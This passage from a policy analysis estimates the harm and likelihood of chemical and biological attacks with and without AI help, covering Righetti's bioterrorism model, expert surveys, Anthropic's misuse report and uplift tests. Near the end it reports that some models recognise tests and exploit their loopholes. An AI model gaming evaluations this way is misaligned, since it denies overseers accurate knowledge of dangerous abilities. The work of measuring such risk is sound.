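The main objection to such studies is that the modellers assume the attacker has a usable weapon and exposes a large number of people, and the total follows largely from those assumptions. Giving the cost per 100,000 people exposed makes this easier to see, because the reader still has to ask whether anyone could expose that many. Critics also point out that Aum, which had money and trained scientists, fell far short of the totals in official scenarios.

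A study's purpose also affects its assumptions. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to know whether spending on preparedness was justified, and a planner buying medicine for an emergency has good reason to look at a bad case. Treating that bad case as the average outcome and multiplying it by the number of attempts would be a mistake.

The response to an attack can greatly change how much harm it does. Kaufmann and colleagues found that quickly giving preventive treatment to those exposed was the most important way to reduce the losses. St. Louis Public Radio's *Decade after Amerithrax attacks, nation better prepared* describes a later study, which concluded that a large anthrax attack on a city could put "hundreds of thousands of people" at risk unless they quickly received antibiotics. This figure counts people in danger, but some news reports present such figures as predicted deaths. The number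 of deaths depends partly on the health service, so the same weapon could meet the cut-off for a catastrophe in one country but not in another.

### Why a few outcomes set the average

Scenario totals for non-transmissible weapons vary widely, but for transmissible pathogens the range is wider still. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people whom each case infects. While *R* stays below 1, the outbreak dies out, and one initial case leads on average to a total of

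*1 / (1 − R)*

cases, including itself. That comes to two cases if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Above 1 the formula no longer applies, because the outbreak can keep growing. If *R* is 2, ten rounds of infection turn one case into about 1,000 new ones, and 20 rounds turn it into about a million. A modest change in *R* can therefore make the difference between a local outbreak and a pandemic.

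Statisticians call this kind of harm heavy-tailed, meaning that most outcomes are small but rare large ones determine the average. In an invented example, 990 of 1,000 outbreaks kill ten people each, nine kill 10,000 each, and one kills 10 million. The average is about 10,100 deaths, but it falls to 100 if the worst outbreak is left out. An analyst who observed 100 such outbreaks would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the worst kind, and would probably underestimate the average by a factor of about 100.

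Analysts often describe heavy tails with a power law, in which the chance that harm exceeds *x* is proportional to *x* to the power of −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The worst 1% of events account for about 5% of total harm if α is 3, and about 66% if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average harm is infinite, though the size of the world's population limits the actual harm. A handful of pandemics is too few to measure α precisely, so careful analysts could estimate very different averages from the same history.

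The G20 panel estimated that future pandemics would cause an average loss of more than $700 billion a year. In most years the loss would be much smaller. One pandemic costing $14 trillion every 20 years would produce the same average. The estimate covers all pandemics, and deliberate attacks would cause only some of them. The panel was also asking governments for money, which is a reason to check its assumptions before using the figure.

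Harm from a weapon that doesn't spread has a ceiling:

*Deaths = people exposed × share of them who die*

An analyst can put an upper limit on the harm from a chemical attack by estimating how many people it could reach. The Tokyo sarin attack killed 14 people, about 0.2% of the roughly 6,000 killed or injured. Even if all the injured had died, the toll would have been about 6,000. Deaths can still vary a lot below that limit, from 14 in Tokyo to thousands at Halabja.

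In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue that tests of AI models should concentrate on pandemic-scale harms because pandemics have no such limit. Once such a harm has begun, they write, there may be little opportunity to stop it. They include outbreaks in animals and plants, which might kill few people but do great economic damage, and they count accidents as well as attacks. Their argument is about what to test first, and it does not refute Hersman and Nelson's point that smaller attacks may be much more probable.

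### From deaths to money

To compare deaths with Karnofsky's dollar cut-offs, analysts need a value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

At that value, the 14 deaths in Tokyo come to $140 million and the five from the anthrax letters to $50 million. The 22.1 million excess deaths of the pandemic come to $221 trillion, roughly twice what the whole world produces in a year and more than anyone could pay. The method works for small changes in risk, such as those from a new road barrier, and applying it to millions of deaths goes far beyond that use. The exact total therefore means little, but it still shows that the harm from a pandemic is many times greater than any of the cut-offs.

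The number of deaths needed to reach a dollar threshold also depends on the value assigned to each death. Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* describes an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that used $7 million per death, while VoxEU's *Pandemic divergence* used $5 million for deaths worldwide. At $5 million, Karnofsky's lower cut-off corresponds to 2,000 deaths instead of 1,000. A value based on what people spend to reduce their own risk would be lower still in poorer countries, where people have less money, so a dollar threshold would require more deaths there than in rich countries. Most people would find that hard to defend, and using a single value everywhere avoids it.

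Deaths are only part of the loss. In 2020, Cutler and Summers expected the pandemic to cost the United States $16.2 trillion:

| Type of loss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion |
| 625,000 early deaths | $4.4 trillion |
| Long-term illness among survivors | $2.6 trillion |
| Poorer mental health | $1.6 trillion |

Counting only the deaths would have left out nearly three-quarters of the total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later recalculated the costs, noting that more Americans had died than Cutler and Summers expected and adding between $0.8 trillion and $1.7 trillion for lost schooling. It counted only $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion of the $4.6 trillion in government relief as a real cost, which makes sense because relief payments mostly move money between groups of people. VoxEU reports an estimate that students whose schools closed will lose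 $10 trillion in lifetime earnings worldwide.

The anthrax letters did far more economic damage than their death toll suggests. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports an FBI estimate of $1 billion for the clean-up. One mail centre in Washington took more than two years and $130 million to decontaminate. Researchers at Concordia University later put the total at $320 million, counting detection work in 26 buildings and decontamination in seven, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*. Even the lower total is more than six times the monetary value of the five deaths. The reference publisher EBSCO adds that the government's mail service shut down temporarily, and that many survivors still had fatigue and memory loss years later.

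Many survivors of the Tokyo attack still have vision problems, fatigue and psychological trauma, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan marks 30 years since deadly Tokyo subway sarin attack*. The Japanese government has paid 3 billion yen, about $20 million, to more than 6,000 survivors and bereaved families of Aum's crimes. That is an average of a little over $3,000 each, but governments decide how much compensation to pay, and the amount can be far below what the victims lost.

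A death count also gives equal weight to the deaths of a 25-year-old and a 90-year-old, so some researchers count the years of life or work lost. *Beyond death counts* estimated these losses for the Covid-19 pandemic in 28 European countries, along with 1.54 million excess deaths. Covid-19 mainly killed older people, so an attack on commuters or postal workers might take more years of life per death.

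Fear is the hardest loss to value, because much of its cost comes from how people and governments respond. Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19*, draw on a long line of economic research in which the total loss from a disease includes the cost of preventing it. By that reasoning, the damage from the anthrax letters should include some of the estimated $67 billion that the United States spent on biosecurity in the following decade. If the letters caused even a sixth of this spending, the attack, which killed five people, would pass Karnofsky's $10 billion threshold.

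Attributing all of that spending to the weapon seems too generous, because some of it also protected people from natural diseases, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have led to new security programmes anyway. But the example shows that a limit on how many people a non-transmissible weapon can kill does not limit the economic damage it can do. Analysts who include spending on prevention must also avoid counting it twice. If they treat the price of an AI safeguard as a cost of the policy, they can't also add it to the harm that the policy prevents.

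### How expert panels rank severity

Researchers often ask experts to estimate risks when data are lacking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's answers and can then change their own. One risk, which combined cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with two others for the highest score. The panel gave it a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome, falling to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

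The 21% is much less informative about chemical and biological weapons than it looks, because the experts rated them together with autonomous weapons, explosives and malicious software. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $10 million per death, a million deaths are worth $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would count, while a chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would count only if it also did enough wider economic damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that participants may have had different events in mind.

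An average score also hides how likely extreme harm is. False or misleading information scored 3.44, almost the same as weapons and cyberattacks, but the panel gave it only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. The scale stops at 5, so an event that kills a million people gets the same score as one that kills a billion. When weapons differ mainly in their worst outcomes, the score omits the information an analyst most needs. It would be more useful to ask experts how likely each weapon category is to exceed several levels of harm, such as 100, 10,000 and a million deaths.

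The estimated probability of a catastrophe can change greatly with how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that in forecasting tournaments where a catastrophe required around 800 million deaths, the estimated probability of one by 2030 was only 0.01% to 0.35%. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that there was no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology.

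### The five categories against the cut-offs

The table below shows whether one successful attack could plausibly pass each of the main cut-offs. It leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt or complete such an attack, although Karnofsky's test combines harm with likelihood. The death tolls in the second and third columns are based on a value of $10 million per death. "Contested" marks an answer that depends on disputed assumptions.

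| Weapon category | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage | $10 billion (about 1,000 deaths) | $100 billion (about 10,000 deaths) | Beyond Covid-19 (about 22 million deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical agents | Yes | Yes for states; contested for small groups | Contested | No |
| Toxins | Contested | Contested | Contested | No |
| Non-transmissible pathogens | Yes | Contested; yes in scenario studies | Contested; yes in scenario studies | No |
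| Transmissible pathogens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| Novel agents | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested if they spread; otherwise no |

The Tokyo attack would pass the first cut-off if 37 of its more than 6,000 injuries were serious, which seems very likely. It would pass the second only if its injuries were valued at an average of about $1.6 million each, or if the attack did a great deal of economic damage. The anthrax letters are a closer case. They killed or sickened 22 people, and even the FBI's estimate of $1 billion does not exceed California's threshold for property damage. The Sverdlovsk outbreak, which killed at least 66 people, is clearer evidence that non-transmissible pathogens belong above the first cut-off.

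These pathogens rank above the next two categories largely because of scenario studies. Even the Office of Technology Assessment's lower figure of 130,000 deaths would amount to a loss of $1.3 trillion, so an analyst who accepts its assumptions has to put them above the $100 billion line. But it would be reasonable to leave them below $10 billion if you think a small group could never expose that many people. The evidence on toxins is thinner because no toxin attack on the public has caused losses of this size, so analysts have to assume how many people one could reach.

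For transmissible pathogens, natural pandemics have already passed the first three cut-offs, and the 1918 influenza passed the fourth. The dispute is over whether a person could deliberately cause a pandemic as bad. Novel agents have no record, so analysts have to start with the most similar known category and decide how much worse a new agent might be.

A chemical agent, toxin or non-transmissible pathogen would have to reach at least 22 million people to match Covid-19's death toll, more than seven times the number killed in the worst case of the 1993 study. CB-2 covers novel chemical as well as biological weapons, but it requires harm comparable to the pandemic's, and hardly any chemical weapon could meet that requirement if harm is measured in deaths. If Anthropic wants the threshold to cover new chemical weapons in practice, it needs either a lower cut-off for them or a measure of harm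 that includes more than deaths.

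## How likely an attack is, with and without AI help

Estimates of harm per attack assume that the attack succeeds. To turn them into expected harm, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would try and how many would succeed. There are almost no known attempts to attack with weapons that could start a pandemic, so any estimate for them has to rest on indirect evidence and judgement.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is one of the few public attempts to estimate what a worrying result in a capability test would mean for the risk of an actual attack. Luca Righetti, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, chose a narrow case in which a lone attacker starts an epidemic. "Lone" covers up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic means an outbreak of a transmissible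 pathogen that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate therefore leaves out anthrax, toxins, chemical weapons, state programmes and any group as large as Aum Shinrikyo.

### From the number of capable people to expected deaths

The model multiplies six quantities:

*Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

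Righetti starts with the people worldwide who have enough money to try: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. He estimates what share of each group could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered, then subtracts those who would fail in the real world, for example because the police caught them. He estimates that about 89,000 people could do it today, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000.

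Very few of them would want to. He assumes that each year 0.3 per million of the biology PhDs would put at least a month's work into such a weapon, and a smaller share of everyone else. Combined with the number of capable people, that gives about a 1% chance of an attack each year. An attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

Each of these inputs is a range, so Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing a value for every input each time, and reported the middle result. The table gives his central values. Cells with three numbers list biology PhDs, STEM graduates and others, in that order.

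| Quantity | Today | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| People who could also succeed in practice | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
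| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The right-hand column describes a hypothetical AI model that has crossed two thresholds. In a three-month controlled trial, it has enabled an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus. It has also helped such people write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. The column assumes the model has no safeguards, because Righetti wanted to show what safeguards would have to prevent. The 1.05% figure therefore assumes the test results he specifies and is not a forecast for any model now on sale.

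He values each death at $8.75 million, a figure from an American government agency, so the extra 12,000 deaths a year come to about $100 billion. He concludes that a model with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The deaths meet its threshold of thousands, but $100 billion falls short of its "hundreds of billions".

### Which assumptions carry the result

The number of capable people rises elevenfold in the AI scenario but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to attack. Righetti also doubles the willingness to attack of everyone without a biology doctorate, reasoning that more people will try something once it looks achievable. Multiplying his central values gives a yearly risk of about 1.1% with this doubling and about 0.7% without it, so nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption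 about motives. The assumption is plausible, but no laboratory trial could detect such a change in motives, and uplift studies that measure skill don't support it.

The second threshold, on attack plans, hardly affects the calculation. Righetti leaves the rate of practical success unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel. AI advice would raise the rate, but the additional people who got that far would be less able on average, which would lower it.

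The figures for laboratory success are also uncertain. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. In an earlier exercise, 12 experts put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. Righetti settled on 1% for STEM graduates and 20% for PhDs, relying partly on a survey that implied about 1% and 11%. If the true figure for PhDs were 65%, today's risk would be more than twice his estimate. AI could also increase that risk only by a smaller factor, because a success rate of 65% can't double.

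The likelihood of an attack also depends on how long people keep trying. To estimate this, Righetti looked at terrorist plots and, as a sanity check, at diets and gym memberships. He assumes that about a third of those who put in one month would put in three, and that only 8% would last a year. On the survey's figures, 85% of the expected successes among STEM graduates come from people who work at it for at least six months. An AI model that helped only these people would not change the total much. It would need to bring success within reach of people who now give up after three to six months, which is a more demanding test than most people imagine when they hear that a model "helps novices".

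### Two sets of published figures

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an undated web summary of the full report, says the yearly risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion. The full report gives a possible rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 expected deaths or $100 billion.

The summary's percentages match the median answers from the model's reviewers. But their expected deaths rose by 6,000, not 10,000, and $120 billion for 10,000 deaths implies $12 million per death instead of $8.75 million. The summary may contain numbers from an earlier draft. The full report's figures are the ones to use because it cites research from September 2025, so it cannot be older than that, and anyone can roughly reproduce its results from the inputs it lists.

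The "expected deaths" in the full report should be read with care because they are medians, while expected harm is an average. The simulated death tolls are heavy-tailed, so the average is well above the median. If their spread is roughly lognormal (a bell curve when plotted in powers of ten), the published ranges imply averages about four times the medians, and the extra toll would be nearer 50,000 deaths a year than 12,000. An analyst who compared the median with the cost of a safeguard would undervalue the safeguard. But the higher figure depends almost entirely on the extreme end of each range, where the evidence is weakest.

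### What the reviewers disputed

Eleven people reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Six were specialists, whom Righetti picked partly for their differing published views, and five were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Each reviewer entered their own range for every input and could then override the model's result. The group's median yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

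This is close to Righetti's own result, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because the reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasons before they gave theirs. Despite this agreement, the reviewers' individual estimates differed widely, and for several inputs one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

The specialists differed from Righetti most on how much AI would add. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI, a little under fivefold, while his rose elevenfold. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Subtracting one median from another is a crude measure, but it suggests that the specialists saw more existing danger than Righetti did and less additional danger from AI.

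Reviewers also questioned some of the individual inputs. The superforecasters thought STEM graduates were about three times as likely to attack as he did. Both groups thought people outside the sciences would succeed in practice about half as often. Both also wanted the chance of an epidemic to depend on who the attacker was, whereas he used 20% for everyone. If, for example, an attack by anyone other than a biology PhD had a 10% chance of becoming an epidemic, the risk in the AI scenario would fall from about 1.1% to 0.7%.

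Righetti publishes less of his reasoning about that input than about the others, because discussing which pathogens might spread could itself be dangerous. The precaution is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't fully check one of the six numbers.

### When success needs several stages

Righetti treats success in the laboratory as a single step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into a sequence of stages, an approach meant to give companies a common standard for deciding when a model is dangerous. Some stages mainly require information, while others require materials, equipment or practical skill.

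An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is a product:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*

Here *p₁* is the chance of passing the first stage, and each later *p* is the chance of passing that stage after passing all the earlier ones. Suppose there are four stages, with invented chances of 50%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. If the first stage requires only information and an AI model makes passing it certain, the overall chance rises to 1%. Better information at that stage cannot raise it further, because the other three stages stay as hard as before. If the model also doubled the chance at the second stage, the overall chance would be 2%.

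By the same arithmetic, a high score in a knowledge test may be weak evidence of risk, while help that reaches several stages is much more worrying. Anterola and colleagues add that the practical stages may not stay difficult. They cite work on automated laboratories and AI design tools as evidence that some barriers are weakening, though none of it demonstrates a complete weapon. They describe the product formula's reassurance as "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

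The simple product can also be too low, because some stages have more than one solution. If an attacker can try several independent routes through a stage, the chance that at least one works is

*p = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)*

where each *r* is the chance for one route. In the invented example, suppose the second stage has three routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance of passing it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the overall chance becomes about 1.4% instead of 0.5%. An analyst who considered only one route would have underestimated the risk by nearly two-thirds. The correction is smaller if the routes are not really independent. Someone who fails at the first for lack of skill will probably fail at the others for the same reason.

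A related mistake is to treat the stages as independent when they draw on the same abilities. If half of all attackers are competent and pass each of two stages 90% of the time, while the rest pass each 10% of the time, the average chance is 50% at either stage. That suggests 25% get through both, but 41% do, nearly all of them competent. This is why the formula counts only people who have passed the earlier stages. Reviewers of Righetti's draft made the same point, and he raised his rates of practical success to allow for it.

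### Why one group declines to set a number

Anterola and colleagues use the product formula to set a numerical threshold for cyberattacks, but they don't set one for biological weapons. Cybersecurity researchers can watch AI models attempt a complete attack on a practice network, and they can check their estimates against years of incident reports. There have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in recent years, so nobody has measured the chance of completing every stage, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate both, but there are no data to test their estimates against.

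The paper also finds no existing test suitable as a trigger. A suitable test would have to cover the whole sequence of stages, remain hard enough to tell strong models apart, and be trusted by people outside the company that runs it. Each existing test fails at least one of these requirements.

The paper instead describes the threshold it would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate a range for AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might be met if the chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile, provided the improvement came at the stages that now hold attackers back. Using the 90th percentile is cautious, because a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would be enough. But a doubling alone cannot show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. That also depends on the number of attempts and the harm per success,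 and the paper gives no biological figures for either.

Its refusal to name a number is compatible with Righetti's naming several, because the two have different purposes. A regulator who wants to stop a company from releasing a model needs a trigger that an auditor can verify. Someone deciding whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion on the problem can use a rough estimate, as long as they remember how rough it is. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

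### A larger survey of experts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents gave their forecasts without seeing Righetti's, so in this respect their answers are better evidence than his reviewers'. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

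These percentages are not directly comparable with Righetti's. The survey's death threshold was ten times higher, which should make the event rarer, but the survey counted epidemics caused by anyone, including states and large groups. In both sources, the estimated risk is well below 1% a year and rises several times over if AI removes a shortage of expertise.

The forecast for safeguards is encouraging, since they would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But it covers model restrictions and DNA screening together, and DNA screening would also stop some attackers who had never used an AI model. A developer therefore cannot use the 0.4% figure to estimate how much its own restrictions would achieve.

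The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Righetti reports that for the chance that someone without specialist training could make a virus, even the middle of the distribution spanned several powers of ten. When asked whether anyone already knows of a design that could cause an epidemic, some respondents were fairly sure that somebody does and the rest were fairly sure that nobody does. A median that falls between two such groups may be a number that hardly anyone believes. Righetti also thought some answers about willingness were so high that people must have misread the question, and he gave those little weight. He may be right, but this means his own judgement counted most on the inputs where the experts disagreed most.

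Observing how often such epidemics occur would take a very long time to show which estimate is right. The chance of 50 years without an epidemic of this kind is about 93% if the true risk is 0.15% a year, and still 59% if it is 1.05%. Fifty years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.6.

### Who has tried

Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters. A database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons has 581 entries. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, and individuals made 48 of those attempts.

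Almost none of these people were trying to start an epidemic, so Righetti had to judge which of them might have done so if they could. He finds about two plausible cases among STEM graduates in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 per million people per year. The rate of publicly known attempts by Americans to assassinate their president is about 0.1 per million. For STEM graduates he uses 0.03, which lies between the two. That choice is reasonable, but either end of the range would also be defensible, and moving from one end to the other changes that group's contribution tenfold.

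Public records also miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. If they are right, the public count is too low by a factor of 30. He has no similar comparison for pandemic weapons, so the error there could be larger or smaller.

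Past behaviour may be a poor guide in other ways. Terrorism comes in waves, and jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A widely reported attack could also inspire imitators. Yet Covid-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed the world how much harm a virus can do.

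Motives also differ between weapon categories. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as chemical agents and anthrax. A contagious disease might have killed the people they claimed to be fighting for. That risk might not deter a lone attacker with no community to protect. But it is a reason to expect fewer attempts with the weapons that could do the most harm, and it supports Hersman and Nelson's claim that smaller attacks are more likely.

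### Scientists in Anthropic's threat report

Newer evidence comes from what people have asked AI models to do. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. The report describes five cases in which working scientists sought Claude's help with research that might have supported biological weapons. In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project that might have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The application named a military research institute as the host laboratory.

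Anthropic banned the users' accounts, but CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company could not "assert that they intended harm" or show that anyone would use the work in a real weapon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that in all five cases, Anthropic suspected that the user either had links to a government or military in a country where it does not offer its services, or was deliberately hiding their location and identity.

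Some or all of the five cases may have been legitimate research, so they shouldn't be read as a count of attempted attacks. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and it does not say how many similar requests it missed or how many harmless ones looked just as suspicious. Novices may also be trying, even though none appear among the five. A beginner who asks a crude question gets a refusal, and a company might see no reason to write it up.

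Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The concern is that they may get highly specialised help a little at a time. This fits poorly with a risk model in which a person decides to attack and then looks for instructions. A scientist could receive useful help for years while working in a programme without knowing its purpose, or before its purpose changes.

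### Is the lone novice the right person to model?

Righetti chose lone attackers because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. Well-resourced groups, and perhaps some individual experts, can plausibly make a dangerous pathogen already. His numbers partly support this choice. In his central estimates, biology PhDs account for roughly three-quarters of the present risk from lone attackers but only about an eighth of the increase in the AI scenario. The rest of the increase comes from STEM graduates and others, who are far more numerous.

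That result follows from assuming that AI helps novices a great deal. If models help experts much more than novices, most of the added risk would come from experts, and a trial with beginners would not measure it. The restrictions would also have to be different, because refusing basic questions does little to stop a trained virologist. Trusted access could even increase the risk, since it lifts restrictions for people with scientific credentials, and the scientists in Anthropic's report had such credentials.

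State programmes fit the model worst because they don't arise at a steady rate from a population of millions. It makes no sense to multiply a number of people by the small probability that each is willing to attack. An analyst would instead have to ask which governments might start or expand a programme, what holds them back, and how likely an accident or a war would then be. Karnofsky's second tripwire and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold both concern capable teams, but neither has a published probability comparable to Righetti's for novices.

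Righetti says his figure is better understood as a lower bound on the total biological risk from a model with these abilities. This is fair in that the figure leaves out groups and states, and adding them can only increase the total. But the estimate for lone attackers could still be too high.

### The gap for chemical weapons

Neither of these models covers chemical weapons, though Righetti notes that the same AI abilities might increase the risk from them. The biological part of *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes company thresholds that mention chemical weapons, but it analyses the stages of a biological attack. The US Department of Homeland Security has assessed the risk of chemical terrorism for years but keeps most of the detailed results from the public.

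An analyst could not estimate the likelihood of a chemical attack by reusing Righetti's numbers for pandemics. The relevant skills are different, more groups have shown an interest in chemical weapons, and there is no equivalent of the 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. But chemical attacks have happened often enough to give at least a rough idea of how many people try and how many succeed, so analysts could check an estimate for the years before AI against that record, which they can't do with a pandemic model.

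Righetti calculates that biological attacks with agents that do not spread would need to happen more than ten times a year, with over 100 deaths each, to exceed 1,000 expected deaths a year. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to cause about 120 additional chemical attacks of that size every year to match the 12,000 extra deaths in his AI scenario, and governments would surely respond long before the number got so high. But his range is very wide. If AI's true contribution to epidemic risk were 1,000 deaths a year, ten additional chemical attacks a year would equal it.

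So chemical weapons probably add less expected harm than pandemic pathogens, but how much less is unknown, and a missing estimate should not be treated as zero. A developer cannot use either of these models to justify including chemical weapons in its threshold or leaving them out.

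## What uplift tests found and how developers applied their thresholds

Righetti's estimate of the added risk relies on a hypothetical test result, in which a model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which Righetti co-authored, now reports a real trial for comparison. In it, 153 novices worked in a laboratory, half of them with AI models, and there was no clear difference between the groups in how many completed the main tasks. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards because other tests had given more worrying results.

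Developers use three kinds of test. They give a model sets of questions, they ask specialists to probe it in long conversations, and they run controlled trials in which some people have the model and others don't. Only the trials measure uplift directly, but they are slow and expensive, so developers don't repeat them for every model.

### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. Specialists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how the company's models went from below the specialists' score to well above it within a year.

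Anthropic uses this test only to follow the trend in scores, and doesn't treat outscoring virologists as proof that a model is dangerous. Every model in its comparison beats the virologists, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 39.7% and was considered by the company too weak to need its stronger safeguards. If outscoring virologists were the threshold, Anthropic would have had to restrict models that did much worse in its other tests.

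Longer tasks, which require several connected steps, separate strong models from weak ones better. On one of them, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.64, and Anthropic had set 0.8 as the level for stronger safeguards. But a task counts as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 40% of single attempts would pass 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time. A novice, unlike a specialist, might not recognize the one good answer among five and could spend weeks following a bad one.

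Hong and colleagues make the related objection that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know enough to ask such questions or to notice a wrong answer. A high score therefore shows how much the model can help someone who already knows how to use it.

Low scores have also become less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, and that some exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

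### Conversations with specialists

Anthropic had staff with biosecurity experience from the consultancy Deloitte red-team Opus 4, which means they deliberately tried to get harmful results out of it. Over three days, they questioned the standard version and one without its usual refusals. They concluded that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors that would stop many attackers. They found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker.

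A specialist testing a model can ask follow-up questions and recognise advice that sounds right but would fail, which a multiple-choice test can't do. But the same knowledge makes the specialist a poor stand-in for a beginner. The result is also the judgement of a few people, and without a control group, a developer can't tell how much an attacker could have learned from a search engine instead.

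### Written attack plans

In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence specialists then graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

| Help available | Average score | Ratio to internet alone |
|---|---|---|
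| Internet alone | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Level set for stronger safeguards | 70% (implied by the ratio) | 2.80 |

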